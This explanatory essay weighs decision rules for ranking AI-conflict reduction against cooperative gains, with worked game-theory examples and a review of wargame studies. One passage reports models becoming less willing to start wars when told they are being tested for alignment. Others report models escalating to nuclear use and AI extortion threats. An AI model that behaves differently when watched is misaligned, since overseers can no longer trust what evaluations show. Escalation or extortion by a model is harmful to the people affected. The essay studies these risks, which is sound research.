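# Worst-case and risk-averse decision rules as grounds for prioritizing the reduction of AI conflict

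## What is being ranked, and by what rule?

AI conflict is fighting, coercion or the carrying out of threats between AI systems, or between people and organizations that rely on them, when some agreement would have been better for every side. For example, two states might hand escalation decisions to fast automated systems, and a dispute might grow into a war that neither government wanted. Extortion can also leave both sides worse off, because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. Conflict counts as catastrophic when its harm is comparable to the loss of civilization or worse.

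Some researchers who study the long-run effects of AI hold that preventing catastrophic conflict should take priority over increasing the benefits that AI systems and their users gain from cooperating when no catastrophe occurs. This ranking needs support, because those benefits could be very large and most people would think a peaceful future more likely than a catastrophic one. The support might be factual, if conflict is more likely, worse or easier to prevent than it looks. It might be ethical, if extreme suffering counts for more than a similar amount of happiness. Or it might come from the decision rule, the procedure that ranks options based on their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. Many people feel that when the stakes are this high, one should attend to the worst that could happen, and several formal rules make that feeling precise.

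### Why capable agents might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that intelligent agents ever fight. If they could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome at the start and keep what the war would have destroyed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, contains a simple model of this puzzle. Two countries each value a territory at *d*. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting, so war is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If the territory is worth 100, the first country's chance of winning is 60%, and each side loses 10 by fighting, then war is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first country more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both better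 off than war. If the territory can't be divided, the countries can let a war simulator they both trust pick the owner, with the same 60% chance for the first country. Each country then has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in a war, without losing the 10.

The agenda's explanations of why rational agents fight anyway come from the political scientist James Fearon, who defended three in 1995: private information, the inability to commit to a settlement, and stakes that the parties cannot divide. The simulator largely removes the problem of indivisible stakes, which leaves private information and the inability to commit.

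Private information matters because each country knows its own army better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then values war at 60, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. At least one of them is wrong, but neither will accept a deal the other would offer.

The commitment problem arises even when neither country is mistaken about anything. Suppose both know that the first country's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% this year to 20% next year. War now is worth 50 to it. Next year war would be worth 10 to it and 70 to its rival, so any later bargain would leave it with at most 30. The rival would promise it 55 permanently to avoid a war today, but nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it was stronger, so the weakening country does better to fight now. The agenda's author explained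 preventive war this way in a comment on the agenda's post by the Effective Altruism Foundation, then the Center's parent body, and added that the problem remains even with complete information and divisible stakes. Sudden jumps in AI capability could produce such shifts of power.

Agents can also fight because they have bound themselves to incompatible demands. The Center's agenda illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

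| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver loses 10 in a crash, far more than either could win. The game has three Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the drivers disagree about which of the two is better. In the third, both choose at random, each going straight 10% of the time. Against such an opponent, going straight yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, the same as swerving, so neither driver has a reason to change. Both go straight, and crash, 1% of the time.

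By the same arithmetic, if a crash meant a loss of *C* instead of 10, each driver would go straight with probability 1/*C*, and crashes would happen with probability 1/*C*². With a loss of 1,000, they would happen once in a million games. Each driver's average loss from crashes is 1/*C*, which shrinks as crashes get worse. This result is reassuring about catastrophic conflict between rational agents, but it depends on each driver having accurate beliefs about the other, and on neither being able to give up the option of swerving. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Both drivers have a reason to do this first, and if both do it at once they crash for certain. The agenda, following the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a commitment race.

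AI systems might be much better than people at making binding commitments, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. They may be able to modify themselves, build successors with fixed instructions, and let others inspect the result. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the two add up to 120%. His 2026 paper *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for subtler commitments. An AI might, for example, demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement. The model deliberately does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or hold well-calibrated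 beliefs about each other's commitments, and without those assumptions the reassuring 1/*C*² result no longer follows. Greater transparency is no sure remedy either. It may help a country catch its rival building a doomsday device, but it can also encourage binding commitments, because throwing out the steering wheel only works if the other driver can see it happen.

A last cause fits the definition of AI conflict less neatly. In a 2021 overview of its work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk included among the causes of conflict agents that lack the motivation to find agreements or that want to harm others for its own sake. Two spiteful systems might prefer fighting to any deal, even though the people who live with the consequences would have good reason to want one.

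Whether preventing conflict can rank above increasing the benefits of cooperation depends on how broadly conflict is defined. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, studies settings in which agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. In these settings, it defines conflict as any outcome from which someone could gain without anyone else losing. Its examples range from war to an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Under this definition, every missed gain from cooperation in such settings is a conflict, so preventing conflict and increasing cooperative benefits are the same aim, and neither can rank above the other. The claim that conflict comes first makes sense only for destructive conflict, and its defenders have the catastrophic kind in mind.

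Hammond and colleagues report experiments that fall far short of catastrophe. In one benchmark, fifteen language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. In a simulation with AI agents in charge of eight nations, all five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The results make it hard to assume that AI systems will cooperate by default, but they don't provide a probability of catastrophic conflict.

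### Who puts conflict first

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the main institution behind this view. It took its present name in 2020, when the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute merged their work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It then named its agenda on cooperation and conflict as its main priority for 2021. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates s-risks that are side effects of large-scale projects from those in which powerful agents cause suffering on purpose. Conflict is an obvious route to the deliberate kind. An agent that wants to coerce another will threaten whatever its target cares about most, and a target that cares about the welfare of others can be threatened with their suffering.

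The Center on Long-Term Risk's current work is narrower than its first agenda. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) divides the research into two streams, one on malevolent personalities in language models and the other on safe Pareto improvements. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that make every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs might agree to bargain as hard as before but, if talks fail, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

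Part of the reason for putting conflict first is ethical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* gives the reduction of involuntary suffering as the organization's main ethical focus and holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who accepts this will assign catastrophic conflict an enormous negative value, and may then rank its prevention first even under ordinary decision rules. The 2021 overview acknowledges that the case for prioritizing conflict is clearer on such views than on those of most people who care about the long-run future. It adds that conflict should worry those people too, since it could end civilization or waste enough resources to leave the future far short of its potential.

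The overview also includes an argument about tractability, meaning how much a given effort can achieve. The argument is that preventing catastrophic conflict alone should be easier than preventing it and also securing everything else one wants from advanced AI. The overview responds that the best way to make progress on conflict may be to work on the more general problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and cooperation. It adds that preventing conflict after alignment has failed may be harder than preventing the failure.

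The Center on Long-Term Risk has not shown in these texts that the stakes are large enough. Its post *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* opens a sequence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The post assumes that expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough for the subject "to be worth thinking about at all", and states: "we won't argue for that claim here." The 2021 overview makes a similar assumption about the chances of such conflict. The sequence's assumption is fair enough for its own purpose, since it addresses a different question, whether technical work on conflict would add anything to work on alignment. A later part, *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), looks at how AI systems that try to do what their overseers want could still fight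 in ways those overseers would reject.

Even if the assumption is true, it establishes little about priority, because a problem can be worth thinking about and still rank below others. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself expects the real disagreements to be quantitative, about the likelihood and scale of conflict and how well particular interventions work. Comparing conflict with cooperative benefits requires a way to weigh such quantities against each other.

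### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. The conflict programme makes catastrophic conflict less likely, perhaps through research on how AI systems can make commitments without locking in incompatible demands. The gains programme makes peaceful futures better, perhaps by helping AI systems find and carry out profitable exchanges. Real projects rarely separate these two effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade, but the power to make binding commitments also makes threats credible. The example keeps the effects apart so that it is clear which programme each decision rule favours.

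The terms here come from decision theory. An *option* is something the foundation can do, including doing nothing. A *state* is a way the world might be that the foundation's choice does not affect. An *outcome* is the result of a given option in a given state, and its *value* is a number for how good the outcome is. The *probability* of a state is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

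If the foundation does nothing, a peaceful future is worth 100, catastrophic conflict is worth −1,000, and the probability of conflict is 1%. The conflict programme halves that probability. The gains programme leaves the probability at 1% and raises the value of a peaceful future to 110. The states have to describe how the world would respond to each choice, rather than just "conflict" and "peace", because the conflict programme affects which of those comes about. Three states are enough: conflict happens whatever the foundation does, conflict happens unless the foundation chooses the conflict programme, or peace holds whatever the foundation does.

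| State | Probability | No action | Conflict programme | Gains programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict whatever the foundation does | 0.5% | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Conflict that only the conflict programme prevents | 0.5% | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Peace | 99% | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The foundation does not know which row it is in. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values in each row, each multiplied by the probability of that row. For no action this gives 0.005 × (−1,000) + 0.005 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 100 = 89. This figure is an average, close to what one would get per case over a very long run of similar choices, and no possible future has that value.

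Economists use *risk* for cases where the chooser can assign probabilities to the states, as here, although the word also has its everyday sense of a chance of harm, as in "s-risk". A risk-averse chooser will give up some expected value for a safer spread of outcomes, and might prefer a certain 85 to the gamble whose average is 89. Under *deep uncertainty*, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, no single set of probabilities is justified. If the foundation could say only that the chance of conflict lies between 0.01% and 10%, the expected value of doing nothing could be anything from −10 to 99.89.

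A decision rule ranks the columns of a table like this one. Some rules use only the worst entry in each column and ignore the probabilities, while others use the probabilities but give bad outcomes extra weight. The foundation, or whoever else sets the priorities, applies the rule. The AI systems' own attitudes to risk affect the example only through the 1%, since systems that like taking risks may be more likely to end up in a fight.

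All the numbers are illustrative. The 1% matches the crash rate in Chicken by coincidence, and nobody has measured what either programme would achieve. The −1,000 reflects an ethical judgement. If 0 stands for a future that contains nothing good or bad, then −1,000 makes catastrophic conflict far worse than human extinction, and ten times as bad as a peaceful future is good. That suits someone who fears vast suffering from carried-out threats, but someone who pictures a war that merely ends civilization would put a number close to 0 in the same cells.

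## Does expected value already put conflict reduction first?

In the worked example, expected value ranks the gains programme above the conflict programme. The conflict programme has an expected value of 0.005 × (−1,000) + 0.995 × 100 = 94.5, and the gains programme has an expected value of 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 110 = 98.9. Doing nothing has an expected value of 89, so the conflict programme adds 5.5 and the gains programme adds 9.9. The conflict programme improves the outcome by 1,100, from −1,000 to 100, in one case in 200, while the gains programme improves it by 10 in 99 cases out of 100.

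Someone who wants to put conflict first anyway can object in three ways. They might say that the table understates the loss, because catastrophic conflict would contain far more suffering than −1,000 represents. They might accept the description of what would happen but hold that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Or they might accept every number in the table but reject expected value as the rule, because they think a 1% chance of disaster should count against an option more than it does in an average. People often confuse these objections because each gives special importance to the worst outcomes, but only the third calls for a different decision rule. The first two change the numbers in the conflict cells, and expected value can then put conflict first by itself.

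### Ethical weight or risk aversion?

A strong concern about suffering is easily mistaken for risk aversion, because both lead people to avoid options that might end terribly. A case without uncertainty separates the two. Suppose people will settle 200 planets and must choose between two plans. Under the safer plan, 199 planets will be at peace, worth 100 each, and one will suffer a catastrophe worth −1,000. Under the richer plan, 198 planets will be at peace, worth 110 each, and two will suffer the catastrophe. The averages are 94.5 and 98.9, as before, but neither plan involves any risk, because everyone knows in advance what each will bring.

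There is no risk to avoid here, so a chooser who merely dislikes risk picks the richer plan. A chooser who gives suffering double weight counts each catastrophe as −2,000. The averages are then 89.5 for the safer plan and 88.9 for the richer one, so this chooser picks the safer plan. Anyone who weights suffering this way has an ethical reason to put conflict reduction first, and that reason would hold even if the future were certain.

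Writers on long-term priorities call an ethical view *downside-focused* if, in practice, it recommends making bad outcomes less likely over making good outcomes better. The strictest of these views count only suffering. Others also count happiness, but hold that no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. The mildest set an exchange rate, on which one unit of suffering cancels several units of happiness. In the example, an exchange rate of only 1.88 is enough to reverse the order, and many people who would not call themselves downside-focused might accept that rate. A threshold view puts the conflict programme first however unlikely the conflict is, so long as the programme makes extreme suffering less likely overall.

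Whether a view counts as downside-focused depends on expectations about the future as well as values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but expects the future to go badly, will also spend most of their effort on preventing harm. The strictest downside-focused views might not count a war that quickly ended civilization as a great loss, because it would end suffering along with happiness. Their defenders worry instead that AI conflict could cause vast suffering, for instance if an AI system carried out a threat against beings that its opponent cares about.

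### Where the order reverses

With the example's other numbers fixed, expected value would favour the conflict programme only if the loss from conflict exceeded 1,880. Above that loss, the programme's benefit, 0.005 × (100 + the loss), is greater than the 9.9 that the gains programme adds.

Halving the probability of conflict has a higher expected value than the gains programme if that probability exceeds about 1.8%. If the probability is *p*, halving it is worth (*p*/2) × 1,100, while the gains programme is worth (1 − *p*) × 10. These are equal when *p* is 1/56.

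The order depends as much on the programmes' effects as on the stakes. If conflict still has a probability of 1% and a value of −1,000, the order reverses if the conflict programme removes more than about 90% of the risk instead of half, or if the gains programme improves peaceful futures by less than about 5.6 instead of 10. None of these changes is large relative to the uncertainty in the numbers, so the example shows only that the answer depends on them.

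The break-even probability falls quickly as the loss grows. If conflict has a value of −*L*, that probability is 20/(120 + *L*), which gives the following figures.

| What conflict leads to | Value | The conflict programme wins if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged future, worth half a peaceful one | 50 | 28.6% |
| A future with nothing good or bad in it | 0 | 16.7% |
| The example's catastrophe | −1,000 | 1.8% |
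| A catastrophe ten times worse | −10,000 | 0.2% |
| A catastrophe a hundred times worse | −100,000 | 0.02% |

A nuclear war that destroyed civilization, with no vast suffering afterwards, belongs near the row with value 0. If AI conflict means a war like that, conflict reduction comes first on expected value only for someone who thinks such a war is quite likely, but if it means threats carried out on a huge scale, a probability well below 1% can be enough.

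The possibility of an enormous future doesn't strengthen the case for putting conflict reduction first. If humanity or its successors settle many planets, a catastrophe could involve far more beings than live now, but so could a peaceful future. Multiplying the value of every outcome in the example by a million also multiplies every expected value by a million, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking depends on how large the loss is compared with the possible gains.

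Someone who makes a threat chooses the harm for its effect on the target, so the harm might be far more intense than anything that happens by accident. But people will try to bring about very good futures, while very bad ones mostly require things to go wrong in particular ways. That gives some reason to expect the best futures to be more likely than the worst.

### Threats as a source of suffering

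The Center on Long-Term Risk has made the boldest claim about the size of the risk. In the preface to its December 2019 research agenda, it wrote that strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It was referring to threats against altruistic values, and it gave the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats have already been.

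Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so this is already an expected-value claim. But it compares threats only with other sources of suffering. Threats could be the largest source and still contribute little if every source is small. It also doesn't compare the harm from threats with the benefits of better cooperation, which is the comparison the foundation has to make.

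The discussion under the preface shows how much the answer depends on ethics. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to the worst s-risks. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer when it could let them die out. The reviewer thought the agenda made sense for someone who believes s-risks far outweigh the risk of extinction. For someone who thinks s-risks are worse, but not overwhelmingly so, the reviewer expected other technical safety work to do more good. That work aims at AI systems that do not care about people, a failure the reviewer considered more likely and easier to address.

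Another commenter questioned whether s-risks are so rare. At the time, the Center defined them as events that would cause suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. If an intergalactic civilization spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering beings, that would qualify, even if nearly everyone else in it was happy. The routine side effects of a huge and mostly happy civilization could then rival conflict as a source of s-risk. The Center later changed its definition to suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering.

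In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview, the author thinks catastrophic conflict between AI systems is more likely than many people who care about the long-run future appreciate, because intelligence may not remove several causes of conflict. One cause is noise, which might lead a system to misread another's action as an attack and retaliate. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov might have helped bring about this kind of retaliation if he had trusted a false warning of American missiles. The author grants that some very smart people disagree about the likelihood of catastrophic AI conflict.

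One reason to disagree is that conflict is wasteful, so very capable systems will look for ways to avoid it. The overview accepts that superintelligent agents will often find them, but argues that the dangerous period may come earlier. Alignment may fail before anyone has capable and trustworthy AI systems to help with the problem. Even well-aligned early systems will have to bargain with one another about what their successors should be like, and a mistake at that stage could have lasting effects. These are reasons not to treat the probability as negligible, but they do not show whether it is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

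Hammond and colleagues leave the probability equally open in the part of their report on conflict. They describe military planning tools built on language models, which could cause rapid, unintended escalation if they are unreliable or prone to conflict. They also describe how an AI system could extort others by threatening to reveal private information collected through surveillance, or to hack another system and limit what it can do. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, this kind of coercion could become easy, widespread and hard to detect.

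They also give reasons for optimism. AI systems could mediate disputes, monitor agreements and search through more possible settlements than human negotiators can. If they are reliable enough, they may also make fewer of the errors of judgement that worsen human crises. But the people who hope to use AI to settle disputes will also want to use it to gain an advantage over their rivals. Hammond and colleagues say that greater capability should help agents who share a goal to coordinate, but may make matters worse between agents with different goals. They don't quantify any of these effects.

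### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have looked for evidence about the likelihood of AI conflict by having language models play the leaders of states. The eight-nation simulation that Hammond and colleagues report, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, prompted much of this research. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated crisis lasted 14 days, and the agents chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the pattern of escalation was hard to predict. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

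Payne (2026) reports much more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without knowing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of an all-out attack. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that were concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

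All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Payne had designed the game so that a player's action sometimes turned out more severe than intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about a similar kind of noise, in which the other side misperceives an action, although in Payne's game the action itself goes wrong.

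Some of the aggression may come from the rules. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Players therefore had a reason to escalate further than their opponents, and conceding usually lost them territory. Some players also faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

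League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a simpler test of how much the rules matter. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the assigned objective causes the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe their moves freely, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

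*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses an even starker set-up. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch always won, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. The launch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the scenario and the language of the prompt. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs in every language.

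The largest of these experiments found a far lower rate of nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The models chose a nuclear option most often when advising North Korea, at 31% on average, compared with 10% for the United States.

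Three of these studies used GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the design matters when the model stays the same.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
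| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. Still, GPT-5.2 clearly has no single rate of nuclear weapon use that one could take from a simulation and apply to the world. Even repeating a question can change the answer. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

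Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties, and the economic cost. Adding a sentence to the start of the prompt that told the models they were in a test of their alignment with human values lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. If a model in a simulation suspects a test, its restraint there may be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real crisis.

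Studies comparing models with people have had mixed results. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Max Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis scenarios. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but later diverged, and the models mostly justified their decisions in terms of stability and cooperation.

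### From simulated wars to a probability

Even a perfectly consistent rate of escalation would be only one part of the probability needed. The foundation would also have to know how often such crises will arise, whether AI systems will make or shape the decisions, whether someone will stop them, and how often a first nuclear strike leads to a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that language models will one day decide the course of a nuclear crisis. If they use nuclear weapons 2% of the time, as the highest rates in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark suggest, the chance of such use is 0.4%. If they do so 95% of the time, as in Payne's games, it is 19%. The break-even probability for a war that leaves nothing good or bad behind is 16.7%, which lies between the two, so the choice of simulation would decide which programme the foundation funds even if everyone agreed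 on the 20%.

That calculation assumes that AI systems replace human leaders, which may be the less likely route to war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more concerned about how current AI could affect those people. It could flood them with information during a crisis, speed up escalation and amplify their psychological blind spots. Simulations in which models play the leaders cannot measure this danger, so the true probability of a war involving AI could be higher or lower than the simulations suggest.

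The simulations are more useful for finding ways AI systems can fail. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends open-ended wargames for this purpose but argues that they should not inform military policy without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a language model may both play a side and decide the results of each move, so its assumptions shape the simulated world as well as the moves. In Payne's games, a funder can find many problems for a conflict programme to work on, such as the models' refusal to concede anything.

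The simulations model wars between states, which belong in the upper rows of the break-even table, where conflict has to be quite likely before preventing it comes first. None includes an outcome like the one that matters most to downside-focused researchers, in which an AI system carries out a threat to cause suffering on an enormous scale. For the lower rows, where a probability of 0.2% or less would be enough to put prevention first, the case still rests on theoretical arguments about commitment, extortion and the size of the future.

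## What do maximin and regret rules say about AI conflict?

A funder who can't tell whether the chance of catastrophic conflict is 0.02% or 10% may want a rule that needs no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin, judging each society by how its worst-off members fare. The economist John Harsanyi recalls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin and its relatives were the prevailing answer to choice under uncertainty until the mid-1950s, when theorists realized how often these rules recommend unacceptable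 decisions.

In the worked example, maximin does not favour any option, because the worst outcome is −1,000 whether the foundation funds the conflict programme, funds the gains programme or keeps its money. The conflict programme halves the chance of disaster, but maximin ignores probabilities. Even an option that made the disaster a thousand times less likely would tie with doing nothing. Most work on AI conflict aims to make it less likely, so maximin gives that work no support.

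Maximin would favour the conflict programme if it removed the risk completely, because its worst outcome would then be a peaceful future worth 100. Even a remaining one-in-a-billion risk would restore the tie, as would any other route to an equally bad outcome, such as a war that people start without any help from AI. Researchers who fear threats on an astronomical scale can reply that nothing else would be as bad. They would still need a programme that made such threats impossible, and nobody has proposed one.

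### Breaking the tie with leximin

Leximin extends maximin to options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. It compares their second-worst outcomes, then their third-worst, and so on until a pair differs. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured the same procedure for comparing societies, starting with the worst-off person in each and moving up one person at a time.

When the foundation compares uncertain prospects instead of people, it has to decide what goes on each programme's list. It could list each distinct outcome once, which gives −1,000 and 100 for the conflict programme and −1,000 and 110 for the gains programme. The worst outcomes are equal, so the gains programme wins on the second-worst. Or it could list one outcome for each of the three states, which gives −1,000, 100 and 100 for the conflict programme and −1,000, −1,000 and 110 for the gains programme. The conflict programme then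 wins, because its second-worst outcome is 100 and the gains programme's is −1,000.

Listing by states seems the better reading, since it counts preventing a conflict as an improvement. But it would favour the conflict programme just as firmly if the preventable conflict had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, and its ranking depends on how finely the foundation divides up the world. Suppose the gains programme also prevents some trade conflicts that the conflict programme doesn't. Each programme now leads to −1,000 in two of the four states. The third-worst outcome is 100 for the conflict programme and 110 for the gains programme, so the gains programme wins. But if the foundation splits the conflicts that only the conflict programme prevents into wars between states and wars between companies, the gains programme has three entries of −1,000 and the conflict programme still has two.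 The conflict programme then wins, although nothing about the world has changed.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares the options within each state. An option's regret in a state is how much less value it has there than the best option. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| State | Regret of no action | Regret of conflict programme | Regret of gains programme |
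|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict whatever the foundation does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict that only the conflict programme prevents | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Peace | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1,100 | 10 | 1,100 |

The conflict programme has a much lower maximum regret. If the foundation chooses it and peace would have held anyway, the foundation misses a gain of 10. If it chooses the gains programme and a preventable war breaks out, it misses 1,100. The unpreventable war, which produced the tie under maximin, adds no regret because no choice could have improved the outcome.

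Minimax regret gives the conflict programme more direct support than any other rule without probabilities, and that support doesn't depend on an extreme view of the harm. Even if conflict only halved the value of the future, from 100 to 50, the largest regret would be 10 for the conflict programme and 50 for the gains programme. On expected value, a conflict that mild would have to be 28.6% likely before preventing it took priority. Minimax regret favours the gains programme only if it improves peaceful futures by more than the conflict programme could save in a war, which in the original example means by more than 1,100. Someone who thinks better cooperation could make a peaceful future more than twelve times as good should therefore expect minimax regret to favour the gains programme.

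Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, groups minimax regret with maximin as a conservative choice rule. But under minimax regret, unlike maximin, an option that the foundation will never take can change which of the others it should choose. Suppose someone proposes a reckless race to deploy AI systems, which would make peaceful futures worth 1,300 and any conflict worth −200,000. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reject this proposal. But including it raises the best available value under peace to 1,300, so the regret there rises to 1,200 for the conflict programme and 1,190 for the gains programme. The gains programme's regret in the preventable war is still 1,100. Its largest regret is now slightly smaller than the conflict programme's, so minimax regret switches to the gains programme. A foundation that relies on minimax regret has to decide which options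 count as available, and that decision may determine which programme it chooses.

### Making conflict less terrible

Another way to improve the worst case is to make conflict less harmful. Suppose the foundation could fund a softening programme that leaves the probability of conflict at 1% but raises its value from −1,000 to −400. The programme's expected value is 0.01 × (−400) + 0.99 × 100 = 95. It also changes the other programmes' regrets, because the best available outcome in the war that nobody can prevent is now −400.

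| Option | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −1,000 | 1,100 | 89 |
| Conflict programme | −1,000 | 600 | 94.5 |
| Gains programme | −1,000 | 1,100 | 98.9 |
| Softening programme | −400 | 500 | 95 |

Maximin, leximin and minimax regret all rank the softening programme first, while expected value still ranks the gains programme first. Maximin would rank the softening programme first almost regardless of how much value it removed from peaceful futures. Even if it made every peaceful future worthless, reducing its expected value to −4, maximin would rank it first because its worst outcome would still be −400.

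Some research on AI conflict has this aim. Safe Pareto improvements, such as an agreement to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail, make failed bargaining less harmful. In the dispute over a territory worth 100, the simulation would leave each country 10 better off than a real war.

Making failure milder gives each side more reason to risk it. In the equilibrium of Chicken where both drivers randomize, each goes straight 10% of the time. If a safety device reduced the loss from a crash from 10 to 4, that rate would rise to 25%, and crashes would happen in 6.25% of games instead of 1%. The device would leave both drivers worse off, with an average loss of 0.25 each instead of 0.1. If both kept to the old 10%, the average loss would fall to 0.04. But against an opponent who keeps to it, going straight would gain 0.5 on average and swerving would lose 0.1, so neither driver has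 a reason to keep to it voluntarily. A safe Pareto improvement therefore requires the agents to commit, in a way the other side can verify, to bargain as if failure were still as bad as before.

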